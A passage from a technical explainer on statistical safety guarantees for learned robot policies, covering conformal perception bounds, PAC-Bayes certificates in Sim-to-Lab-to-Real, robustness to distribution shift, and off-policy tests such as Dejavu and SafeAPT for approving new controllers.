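where $U_{\text{new}}$ is its error score. With 99 rooms and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score. If the old and new rooms are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This probability averages over the calibration rooms as well as the new one. An engineer who calibrates once and deploys the robot many times may be relying on an unlucky sample. With 99 calibration rooms, one sample in a hundred would give a threshold that covers less than about 82% of new rooms. A stricter version sets the threshold higher, so that the required coverage holds with a chosen level of confidence over the calibration data.

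*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this stricter version to a quadruped that had to cross rooms full of chairs. A pretrained network drew a box around each chair it detected, but the boxes were sometimes too small or in the wrong place. Each room's error score was the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover all visible chairs from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. The researchers calibrated on about 400 simulated rooms, aiming for safety in 85% of new rooms with 99% confidence.

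The calibration used the worst viewpoint because larger boxes change the robot's route. On the new route, the robot would see the chairs from new angles, and a calibration done only along the old route would no longer apply. A comparison method that averaged over viewpoints enlarged the boxes by 2 centimetres, while the worst-case method enlarged them by 73 centimetres on each side. The robot could still get through because it treated a spot as occupied only if every view so far had marked it occupied, and the blocked area shrank quickly as it moved.

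In 30 real rooms with four to eight chairs, the quadruped avoided collisions in 90% of runs. With the comparison method, it hit a chair in half of the runs. The theorem also assumes that the obstacles stand still, that the robot knows its own position and that its planner never causes a collision when the map is correct. As with the drone, the researchers calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee extends to real rooms only if the simulated ones are representative.

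*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) accounts for changes of route by adding a margin to the old threshold after each policy update, based on how much the new policy differs from the old one. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put error margins around a learned model's forecasts, then checks whether the resulting regions avoid the unsafe states. Its guarantee covers random starting states, so it does not by itself extend to new rooms.

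The calibration runs determine which mistakes the guarantee limits. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates a warning system on successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), the calibration runs all ended with a spilled bottle, so the guarantee concerns how often the backup controller takes over before a spill.

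The main methods compare as follows. All of them assume that the sampled rooms represent those in which the robot will work.

| Method | Data | What it bounds | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Fresh rooms, used once | Average success of one policy | No tuning on the test rooms |
| PAC-Bayes | The training rooms | Average success over rooms and random policies | Prior fixed beforehand |
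| Verification set | Fresh rooms, many runs in each | Share of rooms below a performance level | Valid estimates within each room |
| Conformal perception | Rooms with labelled obstacles | Share of rooms with a collision | Still obstacles, reliable planner |

### When deployment differs from training

The training rooms can come from any distribution, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out, but the guarantee is only as relevant as the process that generated them. Suppose the quadruped has a guaranteed success rate of 88%, and one deployment room in ten is of a kind never seen in training. The robot might fail in all of those rooms, so the guarantee falls to 0.9 × 88%, or about 79%. If every deployment room is of the new kind, the guarantee falls to zero.

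An engineer can instead demand a bound that holds for every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Majumdar and colleagues measured that distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The obstacles around their simulated vehicle had an average radius of about 49 centimetres in training and 60 centimetres in testing. The robust guarantee covers any shift with a divergence of up to 0.0819, just enough to include this change in obstacle size.

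| Training environments | Ordinary guarantee, no shift | Robust guarantee | Actual success of the robust policy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89.3% | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 93.0% | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 81.5% | 92.0% |

With 5,000 environments, even a policy trained on the larger obstacles succeeded only 92.1% of the time, so the ordinary guarantee of 93.0% probably fails after the shift. The robust guarantee holds but is more than 11 points too low, because it must also hold for the worst shift of the same size. More data cannot close this gap, since the robust guarantee would be only about 83% even if the engineer knew that a policy failed in exactly 5.5% of training environments.

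The divergence is also infinite if deployment includes anything that could never occur in training. This kind of robust guarantee can therefore cover a room generator that produces too few glass tables, but not one that produces none. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which stays finite in such cases. The method learns a compressed description of the training objects, alters it to create harder but realistic ones, such as mugs with narrower openings, and adds these to the training set. On a real robot arm, the resulting policy grasped objects better than one trained with domain randomisation. However, the worst-case bound applies to a neural network's prediction of how badly the policy performs, which may differ from its true performance.

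*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) combines the Wasserstein distance with a PAC-Bayes bound on the actual loss. For a shift of at most $r$, the bound adds $rL$ to the average training loss, where $L$ is the most the loss can change when the disturbance changes by one unit. A controller that reacts less strongly to disturbances therefore gets a better guarantee, whereas the Kullback-Leibler version does not distinguish between controllers in this way. In a simulated simple linear system, the ordinary bound failed after the shift for every sample size, while the robust one held. The theory for calculating $L$ covers only linear systems with known dynamics. A collision score has no finite $L$, for the same reason that SPiDR's theorem can fail near furniture.

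In both robust versions, the engineer must choose the size of the shift, and the training rooms contain no information about it. Herceg and Antunes chose a test shift within the certified radius. Guessing which changes matter is hard, as Vincent and colleagues found when they recoloured objects in simulated tasks. Performance fell sharply when they made a can lime green and the floor beige, but a blue cube had little effect on a policy trained to lift one of another colour. They therefore recommend testing the policy directly in the new setting, where the held-out bound applies without assumptions about the size of the shift.

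## Sim-to-Lab-to-Real: a learned shield with a generalisation bound

A learned shield can prevent many collisions, but nobody can prove that its neural networks are correct. A PAC-Bayes bound does not require this proof, because it depends only on how often the whole system, including the shield, succeeds in a sample of rooms. Hsu and colleagues therefore trained a robot with a learned shield and calculated a bound for the trained system. They released a preprint in January 2022 and published the paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

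The method has three stages. In Sim, the robot learns in a wide variety of simulated rooms, where crashes do no harm. In Lab, it adapts to rooms like those where it will work, with the shield always on, and the engineer then calculates the bound. In Real, it enters new rooms. The Lab stage comes from engineering practice, such as testing a self-driving car on a track.

### Training two policies together

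The robot has a performance policy for reaching a goal and a backup policy solely for avoiding obstacles. A distance-based safety critic, of the kind described earlier, estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle. If the estimate is closer than a threshold distance, the backup policy takes over.

At the start of Sim, the critic is untrained, so a shield that relied on it would block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. But if the shield stayed off throughout Sim, the performance policy would never learn to work with it. Hsu and colleagues therefore phase the shield in. At each step, the backup policy proposes the action with probability $\rho$; otherwise, the performance policy does. The shield then checks the proposal with probability $\epsilon$.

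In the simplest rooms, $\rho$ starts at 1 and halves every 25,000 steps. The chance that the shield is off also starts at 1 but halves every 50,000 steps. After 100,000 of the 500,000 training steps, the performance policy makes 94% of the proposals and the shield checks 75% of them.

Both policies learn from the same stored experience, but the recorded action can differ. Suppose the performance policy proposes walking towards the table and the shield makes the robot turn left instead. The backup policy learns from the outcome paired with the left turn, while the performance policy learns from the same outcome paired with walking towards the table. Hsu and colleagues call this action re-labelling.

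Recording the proposed action can teach a policy to rely on the shield. Here, though, interventions usually slow the robot down, which gives the policy a reason to avoid them. The backup policy walks at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second and the performance policy at 0.5 to 1. Hsu and colleagues used SAC, which can learn from older data. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that such algorithms may store either the proposed or the executed action, so the re-labelling was optional.

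### Many routes from one network

A PAC-Bayes bound requires a probability distribution over policies. Hsu and colleagues get one from a single network by giving it an extra input $z$, a list of 20 or 30 random numbers called a latent variable. The robot draws $z$ from a normal distribution at the start of each run and keeps it for the whole run, so each value of $z$ acts as a separate policy. In our furnished room, the quadruped might pass to the left of the table with one value of $z$ and to the right with another.

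The network could simply ignore $z$ and always take the same route. To prevent this, a second network tries to infer $z$ from the camera image, and the performance policy earns extra reward when the inference is good:

$$r_{\text{aug}} = r + \beta\left(\log q(z \mid o) - \log p(z)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $p(z)$ is the probability density of $z$ before any observation, and $q(z \mid o)$ is the second network's estimate of that density given the observation $o$. If the estimated density at the true $z$ is ten times $p(z)$, the bonus with $\beta = 2$ is $2 \ln 10$, or about 4.6. The robot can earn this bonus only by going to places where other values of $z$ would seldom lead it.

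### Choosing among the routes in the Lab

After the Sim stage, Hsu and colleagues freeze both policies. Lab training changes only the mean and spread of each number in $z$, so there are 60 values to adjust when $z$ has 30 numbers. For example, if most Lab rooms have a sofa on the left, training can make the values of $z$ that lead the robot to the right more likely.

The distribution of $z$ from Sim is the prior, and the adjusted distribution is the posterior. The Sim rooms are separate from the Lab rooms, so the prior does not depend on the Lab sample, as the theorem requires.

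Freezing the networks also keeps the divergence between prior and posterior small. If Lab training shifts the means of all 30 numbers by one standard deviation, the divergence is 15. With 1,000 rooms and 99% confidence, the square-root formula in the previous section then deducts 11 percentage points from the training score. The same shift in every weight of a large network would make the bound useless.

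To calculate the bound, Hsu and colleagues simulate 1,000 values of $z$ in every Lab room, which takes a million runs for 1,000 rooms. They allow for the error from sampling a finite number of values and apply the tighter formula that Majumdar and colleagues used.

Sim-to-Lab-to-Real gives one bound for safety and another for success. A safe run has no contact with an obstacle, and a successful run must also reach the goal. The abstract says the bound covers "worst-case safety in each environment", which refers to the worst moment of a run, since a single touch counts as a failure. The bound applies to an average over rooms and values of $z$, so it does not cover the worst room.

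The bound remains valid even if the critic is badly wrong, because any collision the shield fails to prevent lowers the score in the Lab rooms, which in turn lowers the guarantee.

### The simulated rooms

Hsu and colleagues began with bare 2-by-2-metre rooms, where the robot had to get past cylinders and boxes to reach a green door. It saw colour images of 48 by 48 pixels. They used three versions of this task in the Lab: one with the same kind of room as in Sim, one where the robot had higher minimum speeds, and one where it had to arrive facing a particular way.

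Sim-to-Lab-to-Real also used furnished rooms built from 3D-FRONT, a dataset of furniture models and professionally designed interiors. The Sim stage had 500 rooms of 7 by 7 metres, each with five randomly placed pieces of furniture and random wall and floor textures. The camera's tilt also varied. The Lab stage used either rooms with six pieces packed more closely together or the designers' own layouts. The policy received four recent colour images and the distance and direction to the goal, but no depth measurements or map. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds.

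The backup policy cannot stop the robot. At its lowest speed of 0.2 metres per second and its top turning rate of one radian per second, the robot walks in a circle with a radius of 20 centimetres. Its simulated body has a radius of 25 centimetres, so it needs a clear space about 90 centimetres across to keep circling. In a smaller space, it may have no safe action left, even if the critic's estimate is perfect.

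### Distances compared with binary labels

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with SQRL and Recovery RL, the two earlier methods whose critics learn only whether a robot crashed. In the five Lab settings, their method had 77%, 4%, 76%, 62% and 23% fewer violations during training. In new rooms after training, the reductions were 38%, 26%, 54%, 34% and 28%.

Maps of the learned values help explain the difference. The critics trained on binary labels missed many dangerous areas or marked only a thin strip next to each obstacle, which left the robot little room to turn away. The distance-based critic marked a wider area, and its values rose gradually as the robot approached an obstacle.

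The critic may not account for the whole improvement, because the methods also differ in other ways. SQRL samples another action from the performance policy instead of switching to a backup policy, and neither of the earlier methods uses a latent variable to vary its routes. The results are also averages over only five random seeds in the bare rooms and three in the furnished ones.

Training violations were generally more frequent in the designers' layouts than in the other settings, and the method reduced them there by only 20–25%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow spaces, the size of the robot and the complicated images. Simply penalising collisions in the reward did not reduce violations significantly in any setting.

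### Guaranteed and measured safety

The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision, with and without the shield. All policies use a latent variable and were trained in 1,000 Lab rooms. The guarantees hold with 99% confidence, and the measured figures come from new simulated rooms of the same kind.

| Lab setting | Guaranteed, with shield | Measured, with shield | Guaranteed, no shield | Measured, no shield |
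|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rooms | 91.1% | 95.4% | 81.6% | 90.2% |
| Bare rooms, faster robot | 83.5% | 88.7% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Bare rooms, set arrival direction | 88.4% | 93.9% | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| Densely furnished rooms | 63.0% | 70.9% | 25.9% | 33.2% |
| Designers' layouts | 70.8% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 36.7% |

Every measured rate is above its guarantee. One sentence in the paper gives 79.4% and 36.7% as the bounds for the designers' layouts, but the paper's results table lists these as measured rates. The project page by Hsu and colleagues gives bounds of 70–90%, a range that excludes the densely furnished rooms.

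The shield raised the guarantee by 40 percentage points in the designers' layouts but by 2 for the faster robot in bare rooms. The 40-point gain is partly due to a weak comparison, because in furnished rooms the unshielded policies with varied routes did worse than ordinary single policies. Hsu and colleagues suggest that frequent collisions interfered with learning. SQRL, which has a shield but no PAC-Bayes bound, was safe in 71.3% of new rooms with designers' layouts.

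An engineer could also certify SQRL by testing it in rooms it has never seen. If it were safe in 713 of 1,000 such rooms, the lower limit on its safety rate at 99% confidence would be about 68%. If the new method were safe in 794 of 1,000, its lower limit would be about 76%, which is higher than the PAC-Bayes figure of 70.8%. The extra rooms this test needs are easy to generate in a simulator but hard to set up in a physical Lab.

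More Lab rooms can improve the guarantee, the policy or both. In the basic bare rooms, going from 100 to 1,000 Lab rooms raised the guarantee from 79.3% to 91.1%, while measured safety stayed at 95.4%. Another 1,000 rooms added less than one percentage point to the guarantee. In the densely furnished rooms, the same increase from 100 to 1,000 raised the guarantee from 41.2% to 63.0% and measured safety from 58.3% to 70.9%.

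A guarantee of 70.8% allows a collision in 29% of runs. Even at the measured rate of 79.4%, a robot that crosses ten new rooms, with a new value of $z$ each time, has only a 10% chance of crossing them all without a collision. Hsu and colleagues mention homes with children as places where a robot needs a certificate before deployment, and this level of safety seems far too low for such homes.

### Thirty trials in ten real rooms

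Hsu and colleagues ran the real-world test in a Princeton University building, using a Ghost Spirit quadruped with a colour camera. They picked ten locations that resembled the designers' layouts in furniture and difficulty, and ran each method three times at each location.

| Method | Safe trials | 95% interval for safety | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield and varied routes | 26 of 30 | 69.3–96.2% | 23 of 30 |
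| Varied routes, no shield | 13 of 30 | 25.5–62.6% | 13 of 30 |
| SQRL | 20 of 30 | 47.2–82.7% | 20 of 30 |

The intervals are exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) intervals, which assume independent trials. The new method was safe in 86.7% of its trials, above the guaranteed 70.8%. But its interval extends just below 70.8%, so the trials are consistent with the guarantee but don't confirm it.

The new method was clearly safer than the unshielded one, but its advantage over SQRL is less certain. If it and SQRL were equally safe, independent trials would show a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

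Three trials in one room are not independent, because the furniture and lighting stay the same even when $z$ changes, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The shielded robot collided in four trials, so at least two of the ten rooms had a collision. If exactly two did, the 95% interval for the share of rooms with three safe trials runs from 44% to 97%. The researchers also chose the rooms, so the results may not represent a random sample of real rooms.

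In one room, the shield kept turning the robot away from the centre, and all three trials ran out of time. These trials counted as safe but unsuccessful, which accounts for the whole difference between the 26 safe trials and the 23 successful ones. The shield's threshold was −0.10. With a threshold of −0.05, which lets the robot pass closer to obstacles, the robot reached the goal in that room.

But a threshold of −0.05 was worse on average. In simulated rooms with designers' layouts, the success rate was 67.8% at −0.05, 78.6% at −0.10 and 76.2% at −0.15. In one simulated run at −0.15, the shield steered the robot away from the goal and towards a wall, and the backup policy could not get it out. Hsu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold after a little experience in each new room. The original bound would not automatically cover the adjusted shield, because it applies to the shield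 used to calculate it.

Choosing a threshold from the Lab results weakens the guarantee, just as choosing among several tested policies does. With three thresholds, the confidence falls from 99% to 97%.

### What each part contributes

Hsu and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed. Most of these tests took place in the bare rooms, so the effects may differ in furnished ones.

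Skipping Lab training increased the share of unsuccessful runs by 16%, 8% and 14% in the three bare-room settings. Skipping Sim training increased violations during Lab training by 60%, 11% and 65%. In both cases, the second figure was the smallest, as in the comparison of critics.

Phasing in the shield was a compromise between safety and learning. If the shield stayed off throughout Sim, violations accumulated at a constant rate and the success rate fluctuated widely. Having the shield on from the start roughly halved the violations compared with phasing it in. This made little difference to success in the bare rooms, but in the furnished rooms the robot explored too little and learned less. Letting the backup policy choose every action also halved the violations, but the success rate in the bare rooms was very low.

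Without the bonus for varied routes, almost every value of $z$ produced the same route. The robot then had the fewest violations during Lab training but the most unsuccessful runs in new rooms. If its one route was blocked, changing the probabilities of $z$ could not help. The number of values in $z$ had little effect. Also adding $z$ to the backup policy made training harder and did not improve the results.

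The weight on the divergence during Lab training also affected the guarantee. With 500 densely furnished Lab rooms, the guaranteed success rate was 51.2% with a weight of 1, 57.8% with 2 and 55.7% with 5. A low weight lets the posterior move far from the prior, which increases the deduction, while a high weight prevents useful changes. The bound over rooms holds for every posterior at once, so choosing among these weights, unlike choosing among thresholds, does not reduce its confidence.

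### Whether the bound reaches real rooms

The theorem covers new rooms drawn from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, which were simulated in these experiments. The 70.8% guarantee therefore extends to the real world only if the real rooms, camera and robot match the simulated distribution.

That distribution leaves out many ordinary homes. Hsu and colleagues rejected many of the designers' layouts because they were too crowded or had no path wide enough for the robot. They kept about 2,000, with at least a metre between pieces of furniture. A real room with chairs 60 centimetres apart is outside the guarantee, even if the simulator reproduces every chair perfectly.

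Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes no shift between Lab and Real. In defence of this assumption, they say they used realistic furniture and layouts, a motion model fitted to the real robot, and matching camera positions. They also point out that real-world tests in earlier PAC-Bayes work consistently agreed with the bounds, and argue that a certificate is useful even if conditions change slightly.

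These measures make the assumption more plausible, but they do not bound the remaining difference. As with the unfamiliar rooms in the previous section, even a small shift could lower the guarantee.

A physical Lab would avoid this problem if its rooms were a random sample of those where the robot will work. Hsu and colleagues estimate that a guarantee within 10% of actual performance needs at least a few hundred environments. That is impractical for most university laboratories, but they think companies with large warehouses or fleets of test vehicles could manage it.

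The robot would also crash often in a physical Lab. Lab training in the furnished rooms took 3 million steps, which is at least 15,000 runs of up to 200 steps. At the final policy's measured collision rate of 20.6%, the robot would collide more than 3,000 times. The million runs used to calculate the bound could take up to 231 days at 20 seconds each. Hsu and colleagues point out that the theorem requires evaluation in every Lab room but not training in every one, so a company could train in fewer rooms. Fewer evaluation runs per room would also save time but would weaken the bound.

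Another possibility is to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this approach to seek a valid confidence interval for real-world performance. The real test environments must still be a random sample of those the robot will encounter.

### Later work on training with a shield

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training with a perfect shield does not lower the best performance a robot can reach. A perfect shield blocks an action only if it could take the robot out of the viability kernel. The shield therefore never interferes with a safe policy, and its corrections make every other policy safe. As a result, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the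 best safe policy.

Because no learned shield is perfect, Oh and colleagues also tested shields on a simulated car. A shield that relied on a learned critic reduced violations but did not eliminate them. A predictive shield that simulated an escape before allowing each action had no violations in either of two tasks across five random seeds. The shielded policies earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. The predictive shield worked because the car could stop and remain safe, an option the quadruped's backup policy did not have.

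The critic can also get worse during training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that networks may forget what they learned earlier, which makes it hard to guarantee safety after limited training. *FAITH* (2026) addresses this by keeping old records of failures and near misses, so the critic continues to learn from them as the task policy changes. As in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, the task policy learns from the actions it proposes, and the shield corrects them during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* also uses the same shield in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions.

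Other researchers have since tested learned shields for navigation in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The shields succeeded in more than 90% of runs in the kind of environment used for training, compared with 58.5% for a hand-tuned barrier function. The paper presents these results separately from the conditions for a formal guarantee, and its main stated limitation is that the work is restricted to static surroundings.

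Sim-to-Lab-to-Real also used only stationary furniture, so its bound does not cover a person walking through the room. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) adds a moving person to the task of reaching a goal without collisions. Its shield uses only the robot's onboard observations, while the competing shields in its simulated tests receive the person's true position.

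## Testing a policy on real data before it takes control

Real data can support a guarantee that does not depend on the simulator, but running the new policy to collect them may be unsafe. Many robots already have a working policy, and under certain conditions an engineer can use logs of its runs to bound the performance of a new policy that has never controlled the robot.

### Reweighting an old policy's log

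Suppose our quadruped passes two tables as it crosses the room, and at each one it either goes round or cuts the corner. The current policy, the baseline, cuts each corner with probability 0.2. A candidate replacement would cut each with probability 0.5. The engineer wants to use 1,000 logged runs of the baseline to estimate how often the candidate would collide.

The log contains every kind of run the candidate could produce, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects them by multiplying the outcome of each run by

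$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A cut corner contributes a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a detour a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

| Corners cut | Logged runs | Collisions | Weight | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| One | 320 | 32 | 1.56 | 50 |
| Two | 40 | 16 | 6.25 | 100 |

The baseline collided in 4.8% of runs. The weighted total is 150, so the candidate would collide in about 15%.

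This calculation needs no simulator. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. Both policies act in the same world, so the transition probabilities cancel when one run probability is divided by the other. A fixed shield can be treated as part of that world if the weights are calculated from the actions each policy proposes. But if the baseline never cuts a corner, the log doesn't show what happens when a robot does. The baseline therefore has to choose its actions with some randomness, and the engineer must know the probabilities it uses.

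Long runs make the estimate useless unless the two policies are very similar. With 50 tables instead of two, a typical baseline run cuts ten corners and has a weight of about 0.00007. The average weight is still exactly 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on runs with enormous weights that are too rare to appear in the log. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, grows from 2.4 with two tables to about 5 billion with 50. If the candidate cuts corners with probability 0.21 instead of 0.5, the average squared weight is only about 1.9 even after 1,000 choices.

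### A safety test for new policies

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance weighting to decide whether to deploy a policy. The user chooses a minimum expected return and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it has found none, and the probability that it returns a policy whose expected return is below the minimum is at most $\delta$. The same method can put an upper limit on a cost.

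Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the logged runs to pick a single candidate policy, then test it once on the rest, so that they don't approve a policy that only looks good on the log by luck. Their exact test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of weighted returns, so it is very cautious. They also offer two approximate tests, one based on the normal distribution and one on resampling the data.

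In a simulation where a car had to climb out of a valley, the exact test approved a better policy after 900 runs, or after 400 when the search stayed closer to the original policy. Applying the resampling test repeatedly improved the policy after as few as 50 runs. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this task. It made no such errors in a grid world or in an advertising task built from a large company's data.

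Each new test brings another chance of approving a bad policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* put the probability of at least one bad approval in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The engineer must also fix the number of runs in advance, as in an ordinary held-out test.

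### Dejavu: betting that the candidate is safe

In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess released Dejavu, which removes both restrictions. It trains candidates in a simulator and tests each one on real runs of the baseline. A policy counts as safe if its expected discounted cost is at most a limit $\ell$. Each baseline run $\tau$ receives the score

$$X(\tau) = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min\left(\rho_{0:t},\ \rho_{\max}\right) c_t$$

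Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\rho_{0:t}$ is the importance weight of the choices up to that step. Later choices cannot affect that cost, so leaving them out of the weight reduces the variance. Clipping the weight at $\rho_{\max}$ keeps the score below a known maximum $w_X$.

The recording stops after $H$ steps, so the test adds the largest cost that could still follow, $c_{>H} = \gamma^H c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, this added cost is 0.004 after 1,000 steps but 37 after 100. Short recordings are therefore useful only when the task ends before the recording does.

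The upper limit on the average score comes from an imaginary betting game. Let $Y = X/w_X$, which lies between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be a possible value of its true average. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average is lower than $m$:

$$K_n(m) = K_{n-1}(m)\left(1 + \lambda_n\,(m - Y_n)\right)$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ must depend only on earlier runs. If the true average is $m$ or higher, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A capital of 20 is thus evidence at the 95% level that the average is below $m$.

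For example, with $m = 0.2$ and a stake of 0.5, if every run scores 0.1, the capital grows by 5% a run and passes 20 after 62 runs. A single run with a score of 0.8 would reduce the capital by 30%.

The upper bound $u_n$ is the highest average that the game has not yet ruled out. Dejavu promotes the candidate as soon as

$$w_X\, u_n + c_{>H} \leq \ell$$

Ville's inequality covers every moment of the game, so the engineer can check this condition after each batch of runs and stop when it is met. Statisticians call such a bound anytime-valid. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied anytime-valid bounds to one-step decisions and proposed "gated deployment", in which a new policy is held in staging while the old one collects data. Dejavu extends the idea to tasks with many steps.

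If the condition never holds within a set number of runs, Dejavu rejects the candidate. It can also reject the candidate early if the capital is growing too slowly to reach the target. Early rejection may rule out a good policy, but it cannot make the robot less safe.

The test needs a lot of data. In one of the benchmarks described below, the cost limit is 5, the largest possible score is about 272, and the first test has an error probability of 1.9%. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound implies that testing a candidate whose average score is half the limit takes at least 850 baseline runs on average. At 20 seconds a run, that is nearly five hours of walking. Noisy weights increase the number of runs needed, so training penalises candidates for differing from the baseline.

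### One error budget for endless updates

A company may want to update its robots for years. Giving every test the same error probability would eventually make the total exceed 1, so Dejavu starts with a lifetime budget $\alpha$ and divides it into shares of

$$\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The shares are $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$ and so on. Each share is $\alpha$ times $\frac{1}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+2}$, starting from $k = 0$, so neighbouring terms cancel and the infinite series adds up to $\alpha$.

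In the simplest version, each test gets one share of the budget and fresh data. Later tests get smaller shares and so need more data, but the amount grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the gambler's target. With a budget of 0.075, the tenth test needs roughly 2.2 times as much data as the first, and the hundredth needs about 3.6 times as much.

After a refusal, Dejavu tests the next candidate on the runs it already has. It therefore assigns each share of the error budget to a whole series of tests against the same baseline, and sets every test's error probability before collecting any data. When a candidate passes, the next series inherits that test's error probability. This is valid because a safe promotion uses none of the budget, and if the promotion was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed. Over a long streak of promotions, the error probability settles at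 about $0.65\alpha$ instead of shrinking to zero.

The theorem states that

$$\Pr\left(\text{any policy ever deployed has an expected cost above } \ell\right) \leq \alpha_0 + \alpha$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the probability that the very first policy was unsafe. The simulator's accuracy does not appear. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, which costs time. The theorem does require the following:

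- The first policy is safe, either by design or according to a test on its own real runs.
- The cost of a step has a known maximum, and the importance weights never exceed $\rho_{\max}$.
- The engineer trains and selects candidates without using the current baseline's real runs or test results. Tuning the simulator to those runs and then testing on them would break this rule.
- The runs are independent, with starting states drawn from one fixed distribution.
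- The real dynamics never change.

Many robots work continuously without returning to a random starting position. Tangri and Calliess leave both this case and changing dynamics to future work.

### Three benchmarks with a simulated "real world"

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a two-legged runner with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach goals among hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake with dangerous tiles. The "production" environment, which stood in for reality, was also a simulator but had different settings. For example, the runner's motors were 10–30% stronger there than in training, which made it easier to break the speed limit. The experiments therefore test the statistics under a known mismatch, without the unpredictability of real hardware.

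Each method ran with 20 random seeds. Dejavu had a total error budget of 0.1, with 0.025 for the first policy and 0.075 shared by all later ones.

| Method | How it chooses policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Learns directly in production | Highest reward, but often over the cost limit |
| SPiDR | Trains pessimistically in simulation, deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
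| The 2015 test | Trains and tests on production data | Safe, but hardly improved |
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation, tests on production data | Within its error budget, with the most reward of the safe methods |

Dejavu used 8.7 to 9.6 million production steps on the first two tasks, close to its limit of 10 million. SPiDR's official count was zero, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying several values in the production environments and did not count those trials.

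The results support the theorem less than they may seem to. Even 20 seeds without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a violation is below about 14%, so they could not confirm a limit of 10%.

Clipping also changed some of the weights, which violates the theorem's assumption. Without clipping, the weights average exactly 1, but the clipped weights averaged 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the goal task and 0.98 on the lake. Clipping lowers the estimated cost, so an unsafe policy could pass the test. If the average was 0.80 at every step, the runner's cost could in the worst case be 20 higher than estimated, against a limit of 5. The error was probably much smaller, since the worst case requires all the missing weight to fall on steps with the maximum cost. Still, the evidence that these runs were safe comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

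"Safe" here also refers to an average. In the goal task, each step in a hazard counts as 1, and the limit on the discounted total is 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that spends 8% of its time in hazards forever just meets that limit. A limit strict enough for collisions with people would be far lower, and the test would need far more data.

### Choosing among simulated policies by cautious trials

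When there is no baseline log, or the new task is too different for importance weighting to work, the robot has to try new policies itself, starting with those that seem safest. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first builds a large collection of policies for different goals in simulation. It tests every policy under varied conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and records the policy's worst safety score. For each goal, it keeps the policy whose worst score is best.

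On the real robot, a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, estimates each policy's real safety score. It starts from the simulated scores and corrects them after every trial. The robot may try a policy only if

$$\mu - \kappa\sigma \geq \lambda$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $\lambda$ the safety limit and $\kappa$ the chosen level of caution. Among the permitted policies, the robot picks the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward.

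If the model's predictions and uncertainties are right, each trial has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit for $\kappa = 2$. Over 15 trials, the chance of breaking it at least once could be as high as 34%. It is also hard to check whether the predictions and uncertainties are right, because the model starts from the simulator's scores and has few real trials to correct them.

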